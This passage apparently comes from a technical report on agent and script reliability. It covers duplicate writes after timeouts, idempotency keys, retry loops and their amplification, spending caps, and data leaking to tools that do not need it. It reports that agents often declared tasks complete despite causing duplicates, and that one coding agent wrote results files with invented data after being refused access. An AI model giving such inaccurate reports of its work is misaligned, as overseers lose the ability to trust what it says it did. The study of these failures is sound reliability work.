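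Surprisingly, frontier models duplicated fewer writes when they had no way to look them up. The rate was 13% for these writes, 28% for writes they could look up in an up-to-date list, and 31% when the list lagged. Without a list, the agents asked the operator in 87% of cases, but with one, they trusted it even when it couldn't show a request in flight. LIMBO's operator was unusually helpful, though, since it had access to the true state and always answered after 15 simulated minutes.

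Telling agents to act exactly once also reduced duplicates. When Li removed that sentence for six of the models, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could resolve, mostly because of the weaker models. The rate for late commits rose from 58% to 71%. Ordinary instructions seldom include such a sentence, so the main figures may understate the duplicate rate in everyday use.

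Anyone who read only the agents' final reports would have missed most of the duplicates. In the main experiment, 1,279 runs produced a duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of these runs, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain.

### What reduced the duplicates

In LIMBO's normal setting, only two of the eleven kinds of write that were unsafe to repeat accepted an idempotency key. Li then ran four of the models in a version where all eleven did. The agents attached keys in 98% of the runs with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Late-commit duplicates fell from 61% to 9% and redelivery duplicates from 74% to 7%.

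Li also tested a wrapper around the tools that held back a repeated write until an assumed maximum delay had passed, then checked whether the original had executed and let the repeat through only if it had not. In one set of runs, the late write always executed after 90 seconds. In another, the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours.

| Method | Exactly once, 90-second delay | Exactly once, varying delay | Average run, varying delay |
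|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides alone | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wrapper waits 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wrapper waits 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wrapper waits 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

Waiting even worked better than keys when the delay was short and the wrapper waited long enough, because agents sometimes used the keys incorrectly. When delays varied, an hour of waiting was still too short in 18% of cases. Those figures depend on the range of delays Li chose, but any fixed wait fails for requests that take longer.

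Many client libraries, which programs use to contact a service, retry failed requests automatically without informing the program that made the call. When Li added such retries to LIMBO, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the library repeated the write after a lost acknowledgement before the model could check whether the first attempt had succeeded. A script would have the same problem. Automatic retries are fine for reads and for writes with keys, though they add load to a service that may already be overloaded.

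A more elaborate wrapper, which Li calls the guard, used only the information in the tool contracts. It attached keys where a tool accepted them, checked before each repeat, checked again after any documented lag, and blocked repeats it could not check. It also added a note for the model that the outcome was unknown.

The guard did little for strong models when most tools lacked keys. Claude Opus 5.5 got everything exactly right in 77% of runs with or without it, while the weaker MAI-Code-1.1-Flash improved from 59% to 76%. For GPT-6 Sol, late-commit duplicates rose from 50% to 71% with the guard. The model was told that the guard would check before any identical retry, and it then asked the operator less often and retried more. But the check couldn't detect a request still in flight. A control layer should probably attach keys silently and avoid guarantees it can't meet.

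When every write accepted a key and the guard attached one, 99% of runs were exactly right. The choice of harness hardly mattered. With the normal tools, GPT-5.6 Sol produced duplicates in 35% to 37% of runs in each of the four harnesses. Once every tool accepted keys, it produced no duplicates in any harness, even without the guard.

### A wrapper that checks before it retries

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe a simpler wrapper, which handles a call as follows:

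1. It sends the call with an idempotency key.
2. If the reply is a clear success or a definite failure, it passes this on.
3. If the outcome is unclear, it waits briefly and checks whether the intended result exists.
4. If the result exists, it reports success. If the result is absent, it resends the call with the same key. If the check is inconclusive, it waits and checks again.

Someone has to write the check for each tool, and it has to examine the whole result. In one of their tasks, the agent adds an invoice to a table. A check that only confirmed that the row exists would accept an invoice with a missing amount, so theirs also compares the invoice number and amount.

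Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in a simulator, allowing one retry per call. At the highest fault level, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% in a task that ends with a welcome message, and from 76% to 20% in the invoice task. The success rate in the first task rose from 64% to 100%. However, the comparison favors the wrapper because the unprotected agent was instructed to retry without checking and to omit idempotency keys.

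A separate test at a medium fault level suggests that the check accounted for most of the reduction in duplicates. The agent that retried blindly produced duplicates in about 42% of runs, compared with 28% for the full wrapper and 20% for a version that checked but never retried. Even the version without retries completed the task more often than the agent that retried blindly, because an extra message counted as a failure.

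A similar wrapper that Li tried in LIMBO made almost no difference to three frontier models, which already checked on their own. The fourth and weakest model improved only from 59% to 62%. Neither the wrapper nor the models can detect a request that is still in flight.

### How a model chooses a key

Keys prevent a duplicate charge only if the caller reuses the right one. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tests this with a single decision after a timeout. It treats a retry as justified if the service guarantees that a repeat with the same key has no second effect, or if there is proof that the original attempt ended without an effect and can't take effect later. Without either, a retry can turn out well only if the original request happened to fail.

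The prompts included the service's full rules and the original key, so resending with that key was always safe and completed the task. In some prompts, the researchers added one line with a second key that gave no protection. They varied only the description of this key and ran each version 40 times with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Description of the second key | Reused the original key | Used the second key | Left the matter unresolved |
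|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

Using the second key would charge the customer twice if the original request had executed or was still in progress. Results were similar with new wordings. Luna reused the right key in only 27 of 120 decisions when the second key was described as some kind of "recovery key", but in 113 of 120 when the description was neutral. The word "recovery" may have made the wrong key look like the one to use after a failure.

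Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose the original key every time. All the models ran on only four synthetic tasks with reasoning switched off, so the percentages may not carry over to ordinary use. Single decisions also differ from long tasks. In a supporting test, GPT-5.6 Sol left the outcome unresolved in all 128 decisions, but in LIMBO, which used different tasks and settings, it duplicated 65% of the late commits.

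In a second study without keys, Liu and colleagues found that the order in which the prompt listed the possible actions also mattered. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first. A control layer can avoid this kind of variation by storing the key and attaching it to every attempt, so the model never has to choose a key.

### Scripts that are unsafe to run twice

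A script's outcome can also be unknown, for example if the machine crashes halfway through and nobody knows which steps finished. The easiest response is to rerun the whole script, which is safe only if every completed step is harmless to repeat.

Steps that create or append something are often unsafe to repeat. The command `mkdir release` creates a folder the first time and fails the second time because the folder exists. A command that appends a line to a configuration file adds another copy on every run, without an error. Repeating a database insert also adds a duplicate row unless the database rejects duplicates. Safer versions specify the desired result. `mkdir -p release` succeeds whether or not the folder exists, and an upsert inserts a database row or updates the existing one.

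Administrators use tools such as Chef to set up machines in this way. A Chef script, called a recipe, lists resources and the state they should be in, and Chef runs it periodically to correct anything that has changed. But recipes can also contain ordinary shell commands, which the author has to make safe to repeat, for instance with a `not_if` condition that skips a command if its result already exists.

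In *Testing Idempotence for Infrastructure as Code*, Hummer, Rosenberg and colleagues tested 298 cookbooks, which are packages of recipes for configuring machines, in 2013. Some were versions of the same cookbook. The researchers interrupted runs at different points, restarted them, and recorded what changed on the machine. They called a task idempotent if, after one success, every later run also succeeded and either changed nothing or left a compatible state. Ninety-two cookbooks contained at least one task that failed this test. Shell commands and other scripts accounted for 90 of the 263 failing tasks. A typical example is `mv X Y`, which renames a file and fails on the second run because `X` is no longer there.

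Steps can also interfere with each other. In a cookbook that set the time zone, one step wrote `UTC` to a file and the next changed it to `Etc/UTC`, so every run rewrote the file twice.

A fault in a popular cookbook for the web server Tomcat was harder to find, and only 2 of the 23 test cases exposed it. An early step copied configuration files as the user `tomcat`, and step 21 changed the owner of one of them to the administrator account, `root`. If the run stopped after step 21 or 22 and started again, the early step failed because it no longer had permission to write to that file. Once step 23 had run, a `not_if` condition skipped the copying, so running the complete cookbook twice caused no error.

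These cookbooks are old, and today's may be better, but the release job can fail in the same way. If it posts the announcement and crashes before the charge, running it again posts the announcement a second time. The script needs a saved record of which steps have finished, but even that record can be wrong if the script crashes after completing a step and before recording it. For the charge, an idempotency key lets the script retry in that case without charging twice.

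### Services without keys and callers that change them

A caller can't add protection to a service that doesn't support it. Jena and colleagues point out that a client may send an idempotency key to any server but can't assume that the server will act on it. In LIMBO, three of the four social platforms ignored the key.

Li tested how well a control layer could handle such tools if it could see every request still in flight, which a real one can't. It got everything exactly right in 87% of the runs with a fault. Nearly all the remaining duplicates came from redelivery to services without keys, where the second copy arises after the request has left the caller. In practice, a control layer can either wait, if the service documents a time limit, or stop and have someone investigate. Li wants tool protocols to add a standard key argument, a way to look up the status of every write, and documented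 limits on delay.

A system that prevents duplicates may also be unable to establish whether an interrupted call took effect. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed an agent system at chosen moments and restarted it. The complete system combined idempotency keys with a ledger and a reconciliation step, which establishes the outcome of interrupted calls. It repeated none of 200 interrupted effects, while each of the simpler systems repeated 117. With reconciliation switched off, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes after an effect, the system couldn't establish whether the effect had happened. If this happened to the release job, the customer would have paid once, but the company still wouldn't know whether to send a reminder.

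Even when a service supports keys, a caller can cause a duplicate by retrying the same operation with a new key. In LIMBO, none of the 432 late-commit retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate. In 56 retries, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these produced a duplicate. In two other retries, the agent made up a new key, for example by adding `-retry1` to the old one, and both produced duplicates.

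Some programs calculate the key from the contents of the request, so identical requests get the same key. This works for a script that resends stored data. An agent, however, writes the call again after a timeout. *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026) explains that the agent may reword an argument, round a number differently or add a field. The key then changes, and the service executes the request as a new one. Mansoor and colleagues also include a time interval in the calculation. Presumably, two attempts in different intervals would get different keys unless the wrapper stored the first key.

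Random keys avoid accidental matches, but a script that generates one at the start of every run will use a different key when someone reruns it. Automatic keys can have the same weakness. AWS's client libraries generate a token for a storage volume snapshot if the caller doesn't supply one. The libraries reuse that token for their own retries, but a separate second call would normally get a new one.

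The control layer should therefore create the key before the first attempt, save it, and reuse it for every retry until the outcome is known. It also has to recognize which calls are attempts at the same operation. Two requests to charge 1,200 euros to C-1047 could be one charge and its retry, or payments for two different invoices. Reusing the key for a second invoice could leave that invoice unpaid, while giving a retry a new key could charge the customer twice. The layer can't distinguish these cases from the arguments alone, but it could with an invoice number, which stays the same across retries and differs between the two payments.

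## Unbounded repetition and retry amplification

Repeated calls can do harm even when an idempotency key prevents duplicate charges. If a caller resends a charge a thousand times with the same key, the customer pays once, but the payment provider still has to answer a thousand requests. If the caller is an agent, somebody also pays for its model calls.

People use "retry problem" for three different faults:

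- A caller retries an error that can never clear. For example, the release job's payment key has expired, and the job keeps sending it.
- A loop has no effective stop. Two bots keep answering each other's comments, although no call ever fails.
- Several layers retry the same failure at once. The script, its client library and a gateway each make four attempts, and the provider receives up to 64 requests.

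A cap on attempts limits the damage from the expired key. It may not stop the bots, because each comment looks like a new event. The 64 requests still arrive even though every layer stays within its cap.

### Errors that a retry can clear

Butler Lampson's *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) recommends retrying if the caller can tell whether a call worked and a second attempt has a good chance of success. If each retry costs *r* and each attempt fails with probability *p*, recovering from a failure costs on average

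*r*(1 + *p* + *p*² + …) = *r*/(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.1 this is about 1.1*r*, and with *p* = 0.9 it is 10*r*. If the key has expired, every call fails (*p* = 1), so the total grows for as long as the caller keeps trying.

The right response to an error therefore depends on what has to change before the call can succeed.

| Error | Example in the release job | What has to change | Right response |
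|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | The provider is briefly overloaded (HTTP status 503) | Nothing, it only takes time | Wait and repeat the same call, if repeating is safe |
| Fixable | The amount must be a whole number | The arguments | Correct the value and call again |
| Permanent | The key may not create charges (status 403) | Something the caller can't change | Stop and tell a person |

These classes follow *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026), which calls permanent errors "unrecoverable". It puts errors such as a missing file in a separate, ambiguous class, because the caller may need a different path, a different command or a person's help. It isn't safe to treat a timeout on a charge as transient either, since the charge may have gone through.

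Ordinary programs often misclassify errors. In *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?* (SOSP 2024), Stoica, Sethi and colleagues studied 70 retry bugs in widely used Java systems such as Hadoop, Kafka and Elasticsearch. In 17 cases, the program had the wrong rule about which errors to retry. In eight of these, it gave up on errors that would have cleared, and in nine it retried errors that would not clear.

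Some of the mistakes came from error types that were too broad. Hadoop was not supposed to retry permission errors, but other code wrapped them in a general error that Hadoop always retried. In Elasticsearch, a component that saved a job's results treated the user's cancellation as a temporary failure and kept retrying the save indefinitely. Lists of retryable errors also go out of date. The database HBase went more than a year without retrying a new transient error introduced by a library it relies on.

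### How the placement of an error affects an agent

An agent has no fixed list of retryable errors unless a developer adds one. The model reads the error message and chooses the next step, but the same message can lead to different choices depending on where it appears in the conversation. Woo and colleagues tested this on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

In the first study, the error either stayed in the tool's reply or moved to a note in the user's message, with the failed call removed from the history. The study tested each version with and without a sentence of advice, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." When the error stayed in the tool's reply without advice, five of the six main models repeated the call after a transient error in at most 37% of cases and corrected fixable errors in 2% to 80%. When the error moved to a note, the same five models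 nearly always repeated the call after a transient error and corrected fixable errors.

However, the move made some models worse at stopping. With the note and the advice, Llama-3.1-8B kept calling the tool after permanent errors. Even when told "Do not call any tool again," it stopped in none of 60 cases. When the note came in a new user message after the failed call, the model stopped in 59 of 60. A second study found the same pattern in the much larger Llama-3.3-70B.

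| What the model received | Stopped after a permanent error |
|---|---|
| Error in the tool's reply | 95% |
| Failed call removed, note and advice added to the earlier user message | 2% |
| Failed call kept, same note and advice in a new user message | 100% |

For most other models, the last two versions performed about equally well, so no single placement is best for every model. The advice names the correct action, so these scores measure whether a model follows advice, not whether it can diagnose an error.

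Woo and colleagues then built the last version into the software that runs the model and tried it with a coding agent. In 12 runs, a data service refused the agent access. With this version, the agent made one request per run and reported the problem every time. Without it, the agent averaged 7.7 requests with one model and 3.8 with another, and it wrote a results file with invented data in a third to a half of the runs. With only six tasks per model, these proportions are rough.

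The layer had to infer the class of each error from its wording. On ToolMaze, a public benchmark with deliberately broken tools, it gave the right advice for 29.8% of the explicit errors, the wrong advice for 3.9% and none for the rest. Success on these errors still rose by 10 to 14 points. A program that was given the exact kind of every fault scored 17 to 19 points higher than the layer, even though it placed its advice in the tool's reply, where advice is usually less effective.

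That result is a good reason to include the error's class in the tool contract. If the payment provider labeled an error as permanent, a control layer could refuse an identical repeat, however the model interpreted the message. An agent might still try slightly different arguments, so the control layer would also need to limit failed calls to the same tool.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

A loop can also do serious damage when every call succeeds. On 1 August 2012, a trading program at the US broker Knight Capital kept trading to fill customer orders that had already been filled, and the firm lost more than $460 million (US Securities and Exchange Commission, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

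The program, SMARS, received "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to the markets. An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares it had traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

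In July 2012 Knight installed a new feature that reused Power Peg's activation flag. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation. When orders with the flag reached that server on 1 August, they activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so sent child orders continuously. Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes for 212 parent orders. Another part of its system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but SMARS didn't receive this information.

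A cap on retries would not have helped, because each child order was an ordinary order that the market accepted, not a retry. The SEC faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a control needs only the number of shares requested and the number already sent, so it would work for any program that splits up orders, including an AI agent.

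Knight's other limits weren't connected to anything that could stop an order. The unexplained trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit that no software enforced. The main monitoring tool relied on people to watch it, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but the firm hadn't designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

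Engineers tried to undo the change by removing the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, but incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

### Bots that trigger each other

A CI workflow can trigger itself. Suppose a release workflow runs after every push (an upload of new commits), writes the current time into a version file and pushes the file. That push starts the workflow again, and because the time has changed, there is always something new to push.

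GitHub prevents this by not starting new workflow runs for events that a workflow causes with its own job token, according to its *Triggering a workflow*. The workflow updates the version file once, and the chain ends. The rule doesn't depend on what the change contains or how the workflow decided on it, so it works equally well if an agent wrote the file.

The rule has exceptions. A workflow can deliberately start another through the `workflow_dispatch` and `repository_dispatch` events. Pull requests, which propose changes for others to review, used to run no tests if they were opened with the job token, so people could accidentally merge untested changes. GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) announced that a person with write access can now approve running the tests. The tests need this approval each time a workflow opens or updates a pull request.

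To let one workflow trigger another automatically, a developer can use a personal access token or a token for a GitHub App, which is an automated account with its own permissions. The rule then no longer applies, so it doesn't protect against loops.

In January 2026, a bot in the repository of Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, repeatedly added and removed the same label on an issue, with an explanatory comment each time. The issue page showed more than 4,600 entries. According to commenters in a Hacker News thread, one automation added the label `status/need-triage` and another removed it because it wrongly treated the bot as lacking permission to add it. The comments used the same wording each time, so probably no language model was involved. The bot was a GitHub App, which would explain why GitHub's rule didn't stop the loop.

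Another precaution is to ignore events from bots. The coding agent Devin ignores bot comments on pull requests by default, and its documentation warns that responding to all bots may cause infinite loops with automated reviewers. A bot that ignores only its own comments can still get stuck exchanging replies with another bot. But an agent that ignores every bot also misses useful reports, such as a failed security scan, so Devin lets administrators choose which bots it responds to.

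### Agents with no effective stop

An agent is a loop by design. Most agent frameworks offer a limit on the number of rounds, but developers can leave it out, disable it or put it in the wrong place. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for such mistakes in 6,549 open-source agent projects with a tool called IAL-SCAN, which reads the source code without running it:

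1. It finds the model calls, tool calls, loops, limits and places where the program adds to the conversation.
2. It connects them in a graph, including connections that a framework makes behind the scenes, such as one agent handing a task to another.
3. It looks for cycles that an agent can reach and that contain a costly call or make the conversation longer.
4. It checks whether a limit applies to the whole cycle.
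5. A language model removes likely false alarms.

IAL-SCAN reported 74 loops, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The most common kinds were retries without a limit (17), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents (14). The affected projects make up less than 1% of the sample, but the tool can't detect an agent that stays within visible limits without making progress. A missing limit shows only that a loop could run forever, and the study didn't measure how often one did.

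In 26 of the 68 loops, the model's output determined whether the loop ended. One of NVIDIA's example assistants called the model inside an endless loop. If the reply was empty, the program added "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and called the model again. The loop continues as long as the replies are empty, and each retry makes the conversation longer, so later calls cost more.

An accounting agent at a financial company reportedly got into a retry loop when it encountered an empty value in a ledger and its formatting tool failed. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts that the agent made more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour trying to correct the record, which cost about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions. This account is second-hand, and it cites a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant that doesn't name the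 company. The formatting failure seems to have been a permanent error that the agent treated as fixable.

### How retries multiply across layers

Even callers with strict caps can overload a service together. Suppose each attempt fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a caller retries up to *n* times. The caller always makes the first attempt. It makes the second only if the first fails, which has probability *p*, the third only if both fail, with probability *p*², and so on. The average number of attempts is

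*A* = 1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ⁿ.

Multiplying by *p* shifts every term by one place, so subtracting *pA* from *A* leaves only 1 − *p*ⁿ⁺¹. This gives

*A* = (1 − *p*ⁿ⁺¹)/(1 − *p*).

If each call fails with probability *p* = 0.5 and the caller retries up to *n* = 3 times, it makes 1.875 attempts on average. Mehan and Saluja (2026) call this average the retry amplification factor in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*. When several layers in a row retry with the same *p* and *n*, their factors multiply, so three layers produce up to 1.875³ ≈ 6.6 times the normal traffic at the last service.

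The exponent *d* applies only if calls keep failing at rate *p* at every layer, even after the layer below has used its retries. This can happen when several services are failing at once. If only the last service fails, its first success ends the retries at every layer above it, so the three layers act like one caller making up to 4³ = 64 attempts.

| Failure probability | One layer | Three layers, all failing | Three layers, only the last service failing |
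|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.42 | 2.85 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.88 | 6.59 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 3.44 | 40.7 | 9.99 |
| 1 | 4 | 64 | 64 |

Layered retries therefore add fairly few extra requests when the last service fails half the time, but very many when it is completely down and none of them can succeed.

Mehan and Saluja also simulated a chain of five services, each with capacity for twice its normal load. Each caller retried up to three times, after waits of 100, 200 and 400 milliseconds with some random variation. In the worst scenario, a network fault made 60% of requests fail at three neighboring services. The formula predicts 10.3 times the normal traffic, but the simulated traffic rose only 1.34 times. The main reason is that the simulated services, like real ones, have limited queues and reject requests when their queues are full, while the formula assumes that every retry gets through. The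 waits also spread the retries out, and the simulation ended before the load reached the steady level the formula describes.

The increase was small, but it lowered the success rate from 55.4% without retries to 41.5% with them. Retries took queue places from new requests and used processing time before failing, and many had no chance of success.

Retries also lowered the success rate from 71.7% to 61.0% when only one service failed half its requests. This is surprising, because three retries should bring nearly 94% of requests through while multiplying the normal load of 500 requests per second by 1.875, to about 938, which is below the capacity of 1,000. Mehan and Saluja attribute such losses to full queues and callers that give up waiting, so the size of the effect probably depends on how the simulator handles both. They haven't tested the effect on real traffic.

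They also examined 200 popular Python projects and found retry code in 23. After removing examples and duplicates, they had 113 retry configurations, only one of which randomized its delay. Thirty-five retried immediately, and of the 73 that stated a maximum, 32 allowed more than five retries. None of the projects coordinated retries between services. Nearly half of the configurations came from three projects, and about a third of the projects that the search marked as having no retries did have them. The counts are therefore only a rough guide to how people write retry code.

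### Retries that keep an outage going

Retries can sustain an overload after its original cause is gone, which engineers call a metastable failure. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests per second and normally receives 500. A brief fault creates a queue so long that callers time out before the service reaches their requests. Each caller retries three times, so the service now receives up to 2,000 requests per second. It processes requests whose callers have already given up, while new requests wait behind them, time out and trigger more retries. Even after the fault ends, the service can't recover until somebody reduces the traffic or clears the queue.

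AWS's summary of its October 2025 outage describes a failure of this kind. After DynamoDB came back, the system that manages the machines behind AWS's virtual servers had to renew its leases on them. There were so many leases that the attempts timed out, and the system queued more attempts. Engineers ended the cycle by limiting incoming work and restarting the system's hosts, which emptied the queues.

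A service can protect itself by dropping requests whose callers have stopped waiting, if the callers include a deadline. Callers can help by sending fewer retries during an outage. A fixed retry cap doesn't achieve this because it allows the same number of retries whether the service is healthy or down.

### Caps, delays, budgets and circuit breakers

Each common control limits a different quantity, so a loop can stay within one and exceed another.

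| Control | What it limits | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt cap | Repeats of one operation | Extra load from many callers or layers that each stay under their cap |
| Backoff with jitter | How many retries arrive at the same moment | The same number of retries, spread over more time |
| Retry budget | Retries as a share of all traffic | Repeats that look like new requests |
| Circuit breaker | Calls to a service that keeps failing | Loops in which every call succeeds |
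| Spending limit | Total cost | Harm that costs little, such as thousands of emails |

Missing or faulty limits on the number of attempts caused 13 of the 70 bugs that Stoica and colleagues studied. In one, an administrator could set the maximum to a negative number. The program stopped only when the number of attempts equaled the maximum, so with a negative maximum it would never stop. Stopping when the number of attempts was greater than or equal to the maximum would have prevented this.

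Backoff means waiting longer before each retry, often by doubling the delay. In another ten of the 70 bugs, the software retried without any delay. In one, HBase retried a failed step so rapidly that other work couldn't proceed, and restarting didn't help because the unfinished step was still saved.

Backoff alone can leave callers synchronized. If a thousand callers fail at the same moment and all wait 100 milliseconds, they all retry at the same moment. Jitter randomly varies each wait. With a variation of 25% either way, retries after a 100-millisecond wait are spread across 50 milliseconds, and retries after a 400-millisecond wait are spread across 200 milliseconds. Mehan and Saluja point out that adding jitter usually takes one line of code.

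A retry budget is a shared limit on retries. For example, if each layer may send at most one retry for every five ordinary requests, it sends at most 1.2 times the traffic it receives. During a complete failure, three such layers together send at most 1.2³ ≈ 1.7 times the normal load, instead of 64 times. Envoy and Linkerd, which route traffic between services, offer fixed budgets. Mehan and Saluja propose an adaptive budget that starts at 20% of the normal load. Every second, it is halved if more than 30% of requests are failing or the service reports an overload, and it is raised again once failures drop below 5%. The adaptive budget gives operators five settings to tune instead of one.

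A circuit breaker tracks the share of calls that fail. When that share passes a threshold, it blocks all calls to the service for a while, then usually lets a few through as a test. In the simulation, it blocked calls for 30 seconds once half had failed, and did about as well as the adaptive budget. Neither did better than making no retries. With the network fault, the adaptive budget reached a success rate of 54.9%, compared with 55.4% without retries. These controls are useful because they let a caller retry after brief faults without making a large one worse.

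A circuit breaker should count only errors that indicate a problem with the service. If it also counts requests rejected for invalid arguments, one agent that keeps sending malformed charge requests can trip the breaker and block every other caller.

A control layer can apply all of these controls without any information about the model, but it has to detect repeated calls. This is harder with an agent than with a script that resends the same request, because an agent may reword the request or switch to another tool. Counting all of an agent's calls in a task is therefore safer than counting only identical ones, although some long but legitimate tasks will hit the limit.

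### Spending limits

A spending limit catches loops that other controls miss, because every model call costs money whether or not it succeeds. But many settings that look like limits only send a notification. According to Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026), OpenAI's spending alerts notify the team but let requests continue, while a separate hard limit makes requests fail. Anthropic lets organizations set monthly caps for themselves and for individual workspaces.

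The error for reaching the limit can start a new loop. When a customer reaches a limit it has set at Anthropic, the service returns status 400 with the type `invalid_request_error`, according to Guildwise HQ. Status 400 normally indicates a faulty request, so a harness that checks only the status code might try to repair a valid request. The error message gives the time when access resumes, and the harness should wait until then.

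A prepaid balance doesn't limit an agent's spending if it refills automatically. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent set up by Branden Jenkins, who runs the billing company Maxio. He gave it a prepaid balance that charged his card another $1,000 whenever it reached zero. The agent used up one refill over a weekend and started on the next. Jenkins thought the benefit was worth the occasional surprise.

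The period a spending cap covers also matters. A company that normally spends $60,000 a month on its agents might set its monthly cap at that amount, and the accounting agent could have spent its $50,000 in an hour without reaching it. An hourly cap of $500 would have stopped that agent after about 150 calls, at roughly $3.30 each. A hard cap also stops other work that shares the account, so a runaway test agent can shut down a customer service agent unless each has its own limit.

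### Caps outside the repeated path

A cap works only if it counts every pass through the loop. Suppose the release agent may take at most 20 steps, and the CI workflow starts a new agent whenever one fails. The workflow can run forever even though each agent stays within its cap. Hou and colleagues give a similar example, in which one program evaluates an agent's answer and sends the agent back to work if the answer isn't good enough. A limit on the agent's steps doesn't limit the number of evaluations.

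A loop can also have its exit in the wrong place. In Bisheng, an open-source platform for AI applications, an outer loop called a model for its next step, and an inner loop went through the tool calls the model requested. A `break` statement ended only the inner loop, so the outer loop continued for as long as the model requested tools.

When a loop runs through several services, each one has to pass the repetition count to the next. AWS Lambda runs small programs in response to events, and a program can trigger itself, for example by writing to the queue that starts it. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* explains that Lambda attaches a counter to each event and stops the chain after about 16 runs. This check doesn't depend on what the program does. But only some AWS services pass the counter on, so Lambda can't detect a loop that includes, for example,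 a DynamoDB table.

Stopping a looping program may not stop the repeated attempts to run it. After Lambda blocks the program, the queue can keep delivering the same message until it reaches its own limit. The email alerting the owner to the loop can take up to three and a half hours to arrive.

The control layer could store a single count for the release of version 3.2, outside the agent and the workflow. A restarted agent, a rerun workflow and a helper agent would then all add to the same count if each passes on the release's identifier.

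## Output leakage: data sent to the wrong reader

Output leakage occurs when data reaches a reader or system that isn't entitled to it. A single request that leaks data can do harm even if the caller stays within every cap on calls and spending. Entitlement depends on who the reader is and what they need the data for. For example, the payment provider has to know that C-1047 owes 1,200 euros, but including that fact in the public announcement of version 3.2 would be a leak.

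Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ToolPrivacyBench*, make this exact with a table that has a row for each private fact and a column for each tool. The entry *A* is 1 if the tool needs the fact for its purpose, and 0 if it doesn't. *D* is 1 if the fact appears in the arguments of a call to that tool, and 0 otherwise. The call leaks the fact if

*D* × (1 − *A*) = 1,

which happens only when the fact appears and the tool doesn't need it. For the release job, somebody at the company might fill in the table like this, assuming that only its developers can open the build log:

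| | Payment provider | Public announcement | Build log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of version 3.2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Customer number | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amount owed | Yes | No | No |
| Payment key | Yes | No | No |

Text can leak private data without quoting it. Suppose the announcement thanks "the bank in Lyon that paid for this release", and the company has only one such customer. Readers can work out who it is even though the text contains neither the name nor the number, so *D* has to be 1 for paraphrases too. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) also counts as leaks a reply that confirms or denies a private fact and an edit that reveals one by what it leaves out.

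Data can also leak to a service that the company has approved. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) describes a user who asks for the weather near her oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The agent sends the hospital's name and street address to a weather service, which needs only the city and the date. The user gets a correct forecast, and the service's operator learns that she may have cancer.

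Someone has to decide which data each tool needs, and people don't always agree. Two annotators independently labeled 21,994 fact-tool pairs for Hu and colleagues' benchmark and agreed on 93.1% of them. A control layer that enforces such labels will therefore sometimes block data that a reasonable person would have sent.

### Where the data gets out

| Channel | Who may read it | How data gets there |
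|---|---|---|
| Build log | Anyone who can open the log | A step prints its settings |
| Error message | Readers of the log, or users of an app | A failed connection prints the address it tried, including the password |
| Tool result in a model's context | The company that runs the model | A lookup returns the whole customer record when the agent needed one number |
| Argument to an outside service | The service's operator | An agent fills in an optional notes field |
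| Public comment or commit | Everyone | An agent commits a settings file that contains a key |
| Link or image in a reply | The operator of the server it points to | The address of the image contains private data |

Leaks through error messages are easy to overlook because a job may run for months before it fails in a way that exposes data. GitHub recommends running a workflow with both valid and invalid inputs and reading the logs, since it isn't always obvious where a command prints its errors.

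Once a tool result is in a model's context, a later call may send that data to the wrong reader. If the release agent looks up C-1047 and receives the card details along with the number, the model can copy the card details into any call that follows.

An image in a reply can leak data without anyone clicking on it. The image's web address can contain the data, and a chat program may load the image as soon as it displays the reply, which sends the full address to the server. The reader's chat program makes this request, so a control layer that checks only the agent's tool calls will miss it.

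### tj-actions, March 2025

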